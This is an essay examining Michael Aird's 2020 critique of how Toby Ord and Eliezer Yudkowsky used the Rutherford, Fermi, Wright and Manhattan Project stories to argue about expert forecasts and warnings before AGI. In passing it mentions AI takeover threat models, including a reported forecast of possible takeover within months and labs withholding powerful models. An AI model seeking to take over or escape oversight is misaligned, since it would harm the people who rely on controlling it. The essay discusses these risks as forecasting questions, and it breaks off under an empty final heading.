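# Michael Aird's 2020 reply to Ord and Yudkowsky on failed technology forecasts

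## What Ord and Yudkowsky argued, and what Aird replied

Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) is an essay about a few famous stories in which a scientist dismisses a technology shortly before it arrives. Ernest Rutherford scoffed at atomic energy. Enrico Fermi doubted that uranium would sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atomic nuclei, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. Wilbur Wright despaired of powered flight two years before he flew. Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, had used these stories to argue that nobody should rely on an expert's confident statement that a technology is impossible or many decades away. Aird agrees with most of their conclusions, but he thinks the stories are weaker evidence for them than they seem.

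Aird posted the essay on 8 May 2020, under the username MichaelA, on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI. He had studied psychology and taught at a high school before becoming a researcher and writer at Convergence Analysis, a group that works on strategy for existential risks, meaning human extinction and comparably permanent disasters. The essay grew out of his work there, but he presented its opinions as his own. He intended it as one of a series on Ord's book *The Precipice*. The stories seemed worth checking because they were the main evidence Ord offered on this point and among the main evidence Yudkowsky offered, and because many people who choose their careers and donations with the far future in mind had accepted the conclusion.

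### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the more ambitious of the two arguments. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) responds to people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do, was closer. Part of his response doesn't depend on forecasting. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien fleet due in thirty years and people start thinking about it that day. He also disputes the assumption that some later event will make it clear to everyone when to begin.

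He calls such an event a fire alarm. In his view, a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, worse than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people walk out without looking foolish because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. He draws on a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke. A student alone responded 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time.

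Yudkowsky expects many signs that AGI is approaching but no fire alarm, because people can always argue about what the signs mean. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that narrow methods could master chess more easily than many had supposed. He considered AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, more significant, but still saw no way to know whether it meant that AGI was ten years away. Leading researchers had in effect published their own criteria for an alarm: they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with current tools, once their daily work stopped feeling difficult, and once their systems seemed really intelligent to them. Yudkowsky objects that these conditions will hold only when AGI is nearly finished.

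He also doubts that much thought lies behind the denials. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers, most of whom had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence he got two tentative replies. He also cites a 2017 survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. A random subset was instead asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and gave even odds of that within 44 years. If the researchers had been working from a detailed model of the field, the wording would not have changed the forecasts by 77 years.

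The historical cases support several different points. Wright and Fermi show that a technology can look remote even to the person about to build it. Fermi's reactor also illustrates Yudkowsky's claim that the date of a breakthrough depends on peak knowledge, meaning what the best-informed people know. A scientist of average knowledge outside the project will therefore still say "fifty years" when the technology is already working. Rutherford is an example of a specialist who assumes that something will remain difficult because current methods are laborious. The headlines about Hiroshima show how late the public can learn about a new technology.

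Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, disputes the fire alarm metaphor. Grace (2021) points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a fire alarm was ringing and the person surrounded by actors still stayed put. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have an alarm, but argues that people seldom escape danger by responding to one. Instead, evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, a few people risk embarrassment early, and concern grows, though more slowly than it should. She therefore finds the lack of an alarm much less worrying than Yudkowsky suggests.

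Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that many sceptics remained. This fits both Yudkowsky's prediction that disagreement would continue and Grace's description of concern rising without any single agreed signal.

### Ord's narrower claim

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses three of the stories, those of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright, in one paragraph of *The Precipice* (2020). He concludes that confident denials by eminent scientists give us good reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not to bet our lives against it, because "their track record just isn't good enough for that".

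The argument depends on the stakes. If an expert who is right nine times in ten says a technology isn't coming, that is good reason to doubt it will come, but not enough reason to leave a civilisation unprepared for it. So Ord's argument does not require experts to be usually wrong, and he says as much. In the passage as reproduced on the web page *Existential risks*, he grants that many technologies scientists declared to be just around the corner came decades late or never. He claims only that a technology can easily come earlier than predicted.

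Ord still reasons this way. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, by which he means systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that at least double the pace of science. He also said that he could not rule out its arriving in nine months, and he wanted governments to hedge against both early and late arrival.

### Four claims of rising strength

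Ord and Yudkowsky share their examples, which makes it easy to run their conclusions together. There are at least four claims in play:

1. Experts' confident denials are sometimes wrong. Ord, Yudkowsky and Aird all hold this.
2. Experts' confident denials are often wrong. Yudkowsky sounds as if he holds this, though what he says is slightly different (see below). Ord's argument can do without it. Aird thinks it more likely than not and regards "how often?" as the open question.
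3. People outside the leading project cannot confidently forecast the timing of a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead. This is Yudkowsky's claim. Ord's broad spread of dates is compatible with it, since a median of 2038 with nine months still possible is hardly a confident prediction, but he does not assert it in *The Precipice* passage.
4. There will be no agreed warning before AGI. This is Yudkowsky's main conclusion. Aird largely agrees, or at least finds it plausible. Ord does not make the claim in his paragraph, and in 2026 he told Wiblin that if progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible, which points the other way.

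Yudkowsky writes that key developments very often still seem decades away five years before they show up. This claim describes what people believe shortly before a breakthrough and leaves open how often predictions that a technology is far off turn out wrong overall. Suppose an expert announces every January for fifty years that a technology is at least ten years away, and it arrives the January after the last announcement. The expert was right 41 times out of 50, but wrong in each of the final nine years. Yudkowsky recognizes this, noting that people said powered flight was decades away when it really was decades away, and that they happened to be right. He argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the technology is fifty years away or two, so you learn little about which is the case from hearing an expert say it.

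The claims also need different amounts of evidence. One authentic case is enough to show that experts are sometimes wrong. To show that they are often wrong, you need something like a failure rate, which means also counting the denials that turned out to be right. The claims about timing and warnings need more than history, and Yudkowsky also offers the psychology of the smoke-filled room, the silent panel, and the survey.

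### Aird's reply

Aird's thesis is that the cases "provide less clear evidence than those authors seem to suggest". He still counts them as evidence, and had to repeat this several times in the discussion that followed.

The first of Aird's two arguments is that each case is less clear than it looks. Rutherford's dismissal helped provoke the discovery that refuted it. Fermi, when pressed, put his "remote possibility" at ten percent. The bomb projects ran in wartime secrecy, unlike most technology, and the evidence for Wright's gloomy prediction is his own recollection seven years later. Much of this comes straight from Ord's endnotes, so Aird's complaint about Ord is largely that the main text is more vivid and less careful than the notes, which most readers will never turn to.

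Aird's second objection would hold even if every story were clear-cut. Ord and Yudkowsky probably picked cases that suited their argument, or remembered cases that others had picked for the same purpose. Examples chosen because they were failures cannot show how often forecasts fail.

Aird strongly agrees with Ord's conclusion, thinks that neither author's argument depends on these cases, and suspects that better evidence exists. If all four cases were clear-cut, he says, they would be very strong evidence that an expert's denial is no guarantee, and some evidence that such denials may often be mistaken. He thinks that might be enough to justify working on AI safety now. The cases would not shift his own view much, but he thinks they could matter more to people who start out believing that experts are almost certainly right, and he admits there may be many such people. He also acknowledges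 that he is no expert on the nuclear history, relied mostly on quick searches for that part, and did not look for clearer examples of failure. He remains mostly just very uncertain how far to trust experts' forecasts of technology.

Because Aird concedes so much, his reply mainly weakens the claim that denials are often wrong. It barely affects the claim that they are sometimes wrong. It also removes some of the historical support for the two claims that only Yudkowsky makes, but leaves the rest of their support intact.

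### The complaint that Aird offered only speculation

Some readers thought Aird had not justified even this modest thesis. In the discussion under *Failures in technology forecasting*, one commenter went through the cases and concluded that every fact Aird had checked was accurate. The commenter argued that the Rutherford point helped Ord and Yudkowsky, that Aird accepted the Fermi story as told, and that he offered speculation rather than criticism on the other two cases.

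Aird replied that he had wanted to test each piece of evidence on its own terms and adjust his confidence a little, in a spirit more collaborative than combative. He pointed out that it would have been odd for his check of the Fermi story to expose an error, since the check consisted only of reading Ord's own footnote. He accepted that he had no evidence about what ordinary Americans expected of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima. But he had given some evidence that more people knew such weapons might be coming than Yudkowsky's account suggests, and his argument about selection did not depend on the details of any case.

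The commenter is right that Aird found no factual mistakes, but Aird had only set out to show that true stories can still be weak evidence for a general claim.

Another commenter made a more damaging point, arguing that almost any failed prediction from the twentieth century has some flaw. It was informal or badly worded, or the forecaster lacked access to secret work, so a critic can excuse nearly every failure as not a serious forecast. The commenter thought the important question was whether today's experts state their predictions any better, which Aird had not addressed. Aird said the point had improved his thinking. He granted that in practice we often cannot tell whether an expert's statement is sincere, clearly expressed, or informed by the leading work, so uncertainty about these things in the old cases might not matter very much. He now thought that how the cases had been selected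 was probably the more important problem.

Yudkowsky continued to use the Fermi story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement on the If Anyone Builds It website to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, retells it and includes Fermi's ten percent estimate. Its moral, milder than the one he drew in 2017, is that first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change, even for a renowned expert in the field.

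## The nuclear cases of Rutherford, Fermi and the secret bomb projects

### Rutherford and "the very next morning"

Ord writes that Rutherford, the world's leading expert on the atom, declared one night in 1933 that harnessing atomic energy was "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard discovered the idea of the chain reaction the next morning. Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring and was living in London. Ord's version alone gives the impression that the forecast lasted about twelve hours.

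On 11 September 1933, Rutherford opened a discussion at the annual meeting of the British Association in Leicester. The journal *Nature* reported it under the title *Atomic Transmutation*, and said he had warned those who hoped for power from splitting atoms against "the merest moonshine". *The Times* printed more of his reasoning, which the physics blog Backreaction quotes in *Moonshine in Rutherford's brain* (2011). Rutherford was discussing protons fired at atoms by a particle accelerator, then a new machine. A proton that hit a nucleus could release much more energy than it carried, but so few did that on average the experimenter lost energy. He called this a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and he was right. The blog compares it to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. Europhysics News (2011) also defends the remark as true of single reactions, since only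 a chain reaction could produce a net gain in energy.

If Rutherford had said nothing else, he would be a poor example of a confident denial, because he was judging a method and not forecasting a technology. But A. S. Eve's 1939 biography also reports a failed forecast, in which he said that atomic energy had no commercial value and that we were "not likely ever" to control it well enough to change that. Newspapers tended to drop the technical context. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported simply that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the energy of the atom to be moonshine.

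Szilard also learned of the speech from the newspapers. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968), which his wife and a co-editor transcribed from tapes he made around 1960, he recalled thinking about it as he walked the streets of London. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row, and as he crossed, it occurred to him that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He placed this "about the time of" the Leicester meeting and gave no exact day. In an endnote, Ord acknowledges some debate over the timing and over how much of the problem Szilard had solved.

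He had certainly not solved all of it. He knew of no element that would behave in this way and did not see how to look for one. His first candidate was beryllium, which seemed promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. When he suggested testing a large block of it, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. The main dates come from Szilard's recollections, Europhysics News and the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a short biography:

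| Date | Event | Time since the speech |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard thinks of a neutron chain reaction | Days, perhaps weeks |
| 12 March 1934 | Szilard files the first of his patent applications | 6 months |
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons | 5 years 3 months |
| March 1939 | Teams in New York and Paris confirm that fission releases extra neutrons | 5 years 6 months |
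| 2 December 1942 | The first reactor, in Chicago, sustains a chain reaction | Nearly 9 years 3 months |
| 1951 | A reactor generates electricity | About 18 years |

So "the very next morning" is, at most, when someone had the idea. The technology took nine years and depended on a discovery that nobody had made when Rutherford spoke. His forecast of "not likely ever" was still badly wrong, but the error was more ordinary than Ord's sentence suggests.

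An episode from the years in between may be a better example for Yudkowsky than the speech. Szilard searched for his element until late 1938 and then gave up. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent on the chain reaction, asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission that same month, and the first reactor was less than four years away. Szilard cancelled the letter a few weeks later, after hearing the news. His letter is evidence from the time, rather than a later recollection, of the state of mind Yudkowsky describes, in which a person close to a breakthrough cannot see how to get there.

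Szilard correctly predicted what nuclear technology could do, but he was no better than anyone else at predicting when. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a summary of research for Yudkowsky's institute, credits him with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. The historian Spencer Weart writes that by 1939 Szilard alone had been concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy for over five years.

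### Did the forecast defeat itself?

Aird's main doubt about this case starts from the endnote in which Ord acknowledges the debate over timing. Ord also writes there that Rutherford's confident pessimism grated on Szilard and inspired him to look for a way to do what Rutherford had dismissed. The main text had led Aird to imagine that the discovery was about to happen anyway when Rutherford dismissed it. Aird thought the mistake was less astonishing if the dismissal helped to cause the discovery.

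A commenter under *Failures in technology forecasting* replied that this supports Ord and Yudkowsky. Rutherford could hardly have expected his scoffing to set off a historic discovery, so the story makes technology look less predictable. And if denials regularly backfired, the situation would be more alarming than either author claims, because the dangers that experts dismissed most firmly would be the most likely to arrive. A second commenter, ESRogs, agreed that the point supports Ord and Yudkowsky.

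Aird still felt that there was something in his argument, but he found it hard to say what, and he took that difficulty and the two replies as signs that there was less in it than he had thought. He kept a narrower point from one of his footnotes, that a confident denial of AGI might annoy some researcher into building it sooner. Yudkowsky had noticed something similar at the conference panel he questioned, where the speakers knew that Demis Hassabis was in the room and might set his company, DeepMind, to work on whatever they called impossible. Aird did not think that forecasts generally backfire. He expected ordinary error, plus a weak tendency for forecasts to be right, to outweigh the effect.

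The commenter has the stronger argument, though both sides may give the speech too much credit. Szilard had been thinking about atomic energy before he read it. In 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and told an acquaintance that if he wanted to help save mankind he would probably go into nuclear physics. The Department of Energy biography attributes his idea to James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron and does not mention Rutherford. The reactor also did not depend on Szilard's idea at Southampton Row. Hahn and Strassmann found fission without his help, and groups around Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris then looked for the extra neutrons on their own initiative. Szilard sped up the later work by proposing graphite for the reactor and getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt.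 Still, Rutherford's forecast would probably have failed within a few years of when it did even if Szilard had never read the speech.

Alternatively, Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian of science John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release nuclear energy, and that his public pessimism was "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible weapon. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford did worry that people might unleash the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. But that fear alone does not establish the deception, because he could have dreaded such a weapon and still sincerely believed that nobody would manage to build it.

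Ord mentions Jenkin's theory and says his own point would stand even if the theory were true, since the public could not trust what the leading authority told them. Aird answers that it would then stand only for some subjects. If Rutherford was hiding a danger, his speech is a warning about experts who have a reason to divert attention, but it is little evidence of how well experts forecast when they say what they think. ESRogs, who had sided against Aird on the backfiring argument, thought this argument was significant. On this argument, the speech matters for AI to the extent that AI researchers have similar reasons to play down what they expect.

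### Fermi's ten per cent

Ord writes that in 1939 Fermi told Szilard a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", and that four years later Fermi was personally overseeing one. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives a harsher version, in which Fermi said he was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky adds that a year later Fermi still thought useful nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. He admits he did not keep the citation for this last claim, so it deserves little weight.

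The rest of the story comes from Szilard, again speaking some two decades after the event. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, quotes the account from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to talk to Fermi, and Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium would emit neutrons when it split, and then perhaps a chain reaction. When Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said, "Well, ten per cent." Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and said he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying from pneumonia.

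This leaves unclear what Fermi thought was 10% likely. He may have meant the release of neutrons, a chain reaction, or both together. Ord and the fire alarm essay interpret the figure as the probability of a chain reaction, while another of Yudkowsky's posts interprets it as the probability of nuclear weapons. The difference is large, since Fermi's own experiments helped confirm the neutrons in March 1939, within weeks of the conversation, but the reactor took until the end of 1942 and the bomb until 1945. A bomb also requires much more than a chain reaction, so someone could consistently give the bomb 10% and think a chain reaction quite likely.

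It is also unclear what Fermi was calling nuts. By Szilard's account, Fermi had already thought of the chain reaction and discussed it at a meeting in Washington. Szilard's message, sent through Rabi, was that physicists should keep the matter secret because it might lead to bombs. Fermi may have been rejecting the secrecy as much as the physics. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, describes Fermi as sceptical about the bomb, but also quotes Szilard's recollection that the two men rarely disagreed on technical matters and disagreed from the start about "principles of action". Szilard said that both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

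Aird takes Fermi's 10% estimate at face value and asks whether it was a mistake. A forecaster is well calibrated if things happen about as often as his stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the possibilities he rates at 10% should come true. The chain reaction may have been one of those possibilities for Fermi.

A simple calculation supports Aird here. If Fermi was well calibrated, the outcome he called 10% likely had a 0.1 chance of happening. Suppose instead that the things he called 10% likely really happened half the time, so that the chance was 0.5. The outcome is five times as probable on this second hypothesis, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 against good calibration. Someone who had given the second hypothesis a 10% chance, and good calibration the other 90%, should now give the second about 36%. Even if everything Fermi called 10% likely was bound to happen,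 the ratio would be only 10 to 1.

If Fermi had said one in a thousand, the first comparison would have come out at 500 to 1, so the number he gave matters. A longer list of forecasts would matter even more. If he had made twenty separate forecasts of 10% and ten had come true, the ratio would be about 27,000 to 1. Even 5 to 1 overstates the evidence from a single forecast, which later writers may have picked because it looked like a failure.

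ESRogs found the number important, and said that learning what Fermi meant by "remote possibility" changed how he saw the incident. Another commenter called it a red herring. This critic pointed out that in early 1939 Fermi thought a chain reaction more likely impossible than possible, which shows that most of the information needed to settle the question was not available to him. That would be just as true if he had said 0.001%. What matters for Ord and Yudkowsky, on this view, is how uncertain the future of a technology is, whatever single figure an expert puts on it. The critic also saw little practical difference between a wrong forecast and a correct one that misleads everyone who hears it. If experts who privately believe in a 10% chance of AGI have an incentive to call it "remote", the public still cannot learn from them whether it is imminent. (The critic doubted that today's dismissive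 experts would say anything near 10% if pressed.)

Aird replied that a communication failure can be remedied by asking for a number, as Rabi did. If experts instead estimate badly, asking for numbers may make matters worse, because people may fixate on a precise but wrong figure. He agreed that forecasting new technology is hard, but hard forecasts can still be accurate on average, and checking whether experts' forecasts are accurate requires looking at the numbers they gave.

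The two were answering different questions. Fermi's 10% estimate is essential for judging him as a forecaster, but whether he was well calibrated hardly mattered for deciding what to do in 1939, because 10% was already enough to justify precautions. Rabi's point, like Ord's, was that one should not bet one's life on an expert's doubts. The Fermi story illustrates this very well even if Fermi made no error.

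### Yudkowsky's changing verdict on Fermi

Yudkowsky has not always judged Fermi in the same way. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he argued that Fermi should not have put the probability of a chain reaction as low as 10%. Yudkowsky knew of no physical reason to think one improbable. In his view, existing knowledge suggested by default that a chain reaction was possible, and only some undiscovered fact could have made it impossible. He suspected that Fermi was playing the solemn doubter and had made the number up, and that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's retort, he would have said 1%, or one in ten thousand, or whatever number was low enough to avoid it.

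Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky published what he called an erratum, *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013). Somebody had persuaded him that every route to nuclear weapons, including the one through plutonium, may have depended on the Earth having a significant amount of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Even the huge pile of uranium in Chicago was in effect empty space with a scattering of uranium-235 dust. If every route did depend on uranium-235, nuclear weapons came close to being impossible, and Fermi's estimate "may have actually been justifiable". Yudkowsky could not see why the estimate should be 10% rather than 2% or 50%. He also worried that people can justify nearly any mistake if they look hard enough for excuses and don't question them.

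In the 2025 retelling on If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares return to the earlier complaint. They ask what physical argument Fermi had for his "Nuts!" and his 10%, and suggest that the idea may just have felt crazy to him. They do not mention uranium-235. In a footnote, they consider a different defence, that Fermi might have reasoned from the fact that the Earth had never blown itself up in a natural cascade. They reject it because engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature does not. They add that Fermi was wrong, and that one can always find plausible arguments against things that are true.

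This is a fair reply to "Nuts!", and to anyone who had called a chain reaction impossible. It is a weaker reply to "ten per cent", because an event can happen even when there was a good argument for giving it a 10% chance. Physicists in 1939 also had grounds for doubt. Even after they had found the neutrons, they needed a material to slow them down. By July, according to the Department of Energy account, the plan called for perhaps 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, which Columbia University was reluctant to pay for. The more forgiving of the 2013 posts takes better account of such obstacles. The 2025 page does give Fermi great credit for arguing with Szilard in person and changing his behaviour before he had seen the technology work.

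### Secrecy in the bomb projects and in AI

Yudkowsky also uses the bomb projects as an example, since most people learned of atomic weapons only from the news of Hiroshima. He thinks there is a significant probability that AGI will arrive the same way, with few signs visible outside the leading project until it is finished.

Aird had two reservations. The first was that more people knew about the bomb, or expected it, than this account suggests. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes, and Soviet leaders knew of the German and American ones. It is harder to say how much the Germans knew about the American programme, and Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, could find hardly anything published on the question. Aird conceded that the number of people who knew was still very small. Most people working on the Manhattan Project,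 the American programme, did not know its purpose, and Harry Truman learned of the bomb only on becoming president. A commenter pointed out that Truman had been vice president for less than three months, which makes his ignorance a little less striking.

His other reservation was that the bomb projects were military and secret from early on, whereas in 2020 the leaders in AI were companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. If anything, he found AI research worryingly open. The bomb came as a surprise because of wartime secrecy, so it may be little evidence about a field that publishes its results.

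Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances at AI Impacts, replied that the openness of AI research in 2020 was not very relevant, because what mattered was whether the field would be open when the decisive advances came. He thought it quite likely that it would not be. In that case, only insiders would get advance warning, unless progress was slow enough for outsiders to predict the advances from trends. Aird agreed that the nuclear comparison would be more apt once the field had closed, but thought it might still give no reason to expect a surprise about when the major advances begin.

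The nuclear history favours Kokotajlo, because nuclear physics was open too until shortly before the decisive advances. In early 1939 Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to withhold their results on neutrons. Joliot-Curie refused, the effort largely collapsed, and the findings appeared in journals that spring. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium in December 1940 and wrote it up for the *Physical Review*, but Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the details were not published until after the war. Byers dates the start of the Anglo-American bomb project to late 1941. Under army control, scientists could not discuss anything beyond their own duties, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept Szilard under surveillance. A physicist who judged in the spring of 1939 that the field was too open for a secret breakthrough would have been wrong within about two years.

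AI has since moved some way in the direction Kokotajlo expected. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

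Yet these models and their results are reported in the news, while the Chicago pile was kept secret. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. The field is no longer as open as Aird described, but it is also less secret than the Manhattan Project, which gave the public no visible sign until Hiroshima. Outsiders know that stronger systems exist and roughly what some of them can do. They know much less about how the systems work or what the companies will build next, which they would need to know to forecast when the next advance will come. If the companies keep their best models to themselves, outsiders will depend even more on leaks and on what the companies choose to announce.

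## What Wilbur Wright predicted about flight

Ord writes that everyone knows eminent scientists dismissed heavier-than-air flight, but fewer know that Wilbur Wright thought it was "at least fifty years away" just two years before he flew. Yudkowsky tells the same story. In an endnote, Ord cites a speech Wilbur gave seven years after the supposed prediction.

According to Aviation Quotations, an online collection, Wilbur gave the speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France. He confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. This proof of his "inability as a prophet" had shocked him so much that he had "ever since refrained from all prediction".

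Wright's claim that he had avoided predictions since then was untrue. Ten months earlier he had defended one of his predictions in a letter (see below), and in the same speech he said aviation was certain to have a magnificent future. He was joking at his own expense to the people giving him a medal, so his exact words may not be reliable.

In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird says Wilbur may have sincerely made a wrong forecast in 1901, but he lists three other possibilities. Wilbur may have invented the story to make his achievement sound more remarkable. He may have honestly misremembered a remark that had become exaggerated over the years. Or he may have said it in a moment of frustration, without meaning it as a forecast. Aird does not try to decide between these explanations, but the brothers' letters and later recollections make it possible to assess them further.

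### The summer of 1901

The Wrights, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, took their second glider to the dunes near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in July 1901. According to Flying magazine, it had a 22-foot wingspan and weighed nearly twice as much as the first. On the first day it went nose-first into the sand, and although Wilbur once glided 315 feet, he was never in control. The brothers flattened the curve of the wings, which stopped the pitching, and on 8 August he glided 389 feet. The next day a wingtip dropped, the glider hit the sand, and Wilbur was thrown forward through the elevator, the control surface at the front.

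Two discoveries discouraged the brothers more than the crashes did. Kelly's *The Wright Brothers* (1943), a biography that Orville authorised, explains that they steered by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. They found that the steeper side sometimes sank instead, and they began to suspect that the published tables of air pressure that everybody relied on were wrong. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written a well-known book on flying machines, had watched some of the trials and assured them that nobody had ever done better, but Wilbur was still ready to give up.

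His papers from the time confirm the change of mood. On 30 July 1901 he noted in his diary that the sideways balance of the machine was all that could be desired, an entry reproduced in the Smithsonian's *Research and Experiment*. On 22 August, the day he got home, he wrote to Octave Chanute of a last week "without very great results" and a finding about turns that "completely upsets our theories". He thought it very doubtful that they would return in October, but he wrote nothing about when men would fly.

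In September 1900, before his first glider had flown, Wilbur Wright told his father that he believed flight was possible, but that he did not strongly expect to solve the problem then "or possibly any time".

### Three versions of one remark

The prediction itself survives only in later tellings:

| When | Who | What Wilbur had predicted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1908 | Wilbur, in the Paris speech | Men would not fly for fifty years |
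| About 1911 | Wilbur, in writing | Men would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime" |
| 1943 | Kelly, from Orville's memory | Man would not fly within a thousand years |

The middle version is the hardest to date. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes it without a date or an occasion, and Flying dates the passage containing it to "a decade later". The passage cannot be from much more than a decade later, because Wilbur died in 1912. By then the brothers were in court over their patent, which gave them some reason to stress how hard the problem had looked.

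The first two versions amount to the same forecast. Wilbur was 34 in August 1901 and Orville had just turned 30, so in fifty years they would have been 84 and 80. The thousand-year version is a different forecast, and Mississippi State University compares it to the fish that grows each time the angler describes it.

In all three versions, Wilbur left Kitty Hawk believing that he would not live to see anyone fly. The versions differ on the number of years, and they don't show how seriously he meant it. They are not independent, because two come from Wilbur and the third comes from Orville, the brother he was talking to, who had had 35 years to hear the public version and who read and corrected Kelly's manuscript. All three date from after the brothers' success, when a gloomy remark made a better story. Szilard's account of Fermi's "ten per cent" likewise dates from long after the reactor.

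Of Aird's alternatives, outright invention looks the least likely. The August letter shows that Wilbur was discouraged, and in the written version he gave sober reasons for his forecast: the time and money the brothers had spent, the progress they had made and the distance still to go. Memory probably distorted the number in at least one version. Exaggeration would explain the thousand years, but it fits the written version less well, because Wilbur called his remark a "prediction" there. He most likely meant it, at least for a while, but the figure of fifty years probably deserves no weight.

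### How long the gloom lasted

A week after the brothers got home, Chanute invited Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers had been almost ready to give up aeronautics, and preparing the speech made Wilbur review all their work. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, his speech of 18 September, Wright (1901) told the engineers that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone had worked out how to balance and steer a machine in flight. This is compatible with a forecast of fifty years, since he gave no date for solving the problem of balance, but it is an odd thing for him to say if he had ruled out flight in his lifetime four weeks earlier.

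Wilbur also told the engineers that the published tables contained serious errors. Orville, back in Dayton, worried about what would happen if the tables were right. According to Kelly, Orville built a small wind tunnel from an old box and tested curved surfaces in it for a day. The brothers then built a better tunnel and measured more than two hundred wing shapes before Christmas. They still weren't sure they would ever build another glider. But by 24 October Wilbur was telling his father that they were certain to produce a much more accurate table than the one everyone used, which was by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal.

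The new figures worked. Renstrom (2003), in the chronology *Wilbur & Orville Wright*, counts between 700 and 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902, the longest over 622 feet. That December the brothers began planning a machine with an engine. On 17 December 1903 they made four powered flights, the last covering 852 feet in 59 seconds.

So Wilbur's pessimism lasted some months at most. Ord's "just two years before" is accurate, but it compares the outcome with Wilbur's lowest point. A year before the flight, he would have given a much more hopeful answer. This fits Yudkowsky's argument better than Ord's, because Yudkowsky already grants that inventors stop thinking a technology is remote once they see how to build it. Yudkowsky says Fermi had reached that stage by three months before the reactor ran, and Wilbur seems to have reached it about a year before the flight.

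Aird also objects that even a sincere remark, made once and in private, may tell us little about how far to trust experts' public forecasts. This is a good point against Ord, whose conclusion concerns confident denials by eminent scientists, because in 1901 Wilbur was a little-known bicycle maker talking to his brother. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky, who wants to show how things look to a person close to a breakthrough. A private remark is better evidence of that than a public one, because the speaker isn't trying to impress an audience or protect a reputation.

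The remark was also nearly self-fulfilling. Kelly thinks that the brothers might have stopped without Chanute's urging, and that without the Chicago speech they would probably never have built the wind tunnel. If they had given up, flight would have come later and Wilbur's prediction would have looked more accurate. If Rutherford's scoffing did spur Szilard on, it instead helped prove Rutherford wrong.

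### The forecast that survives in writing

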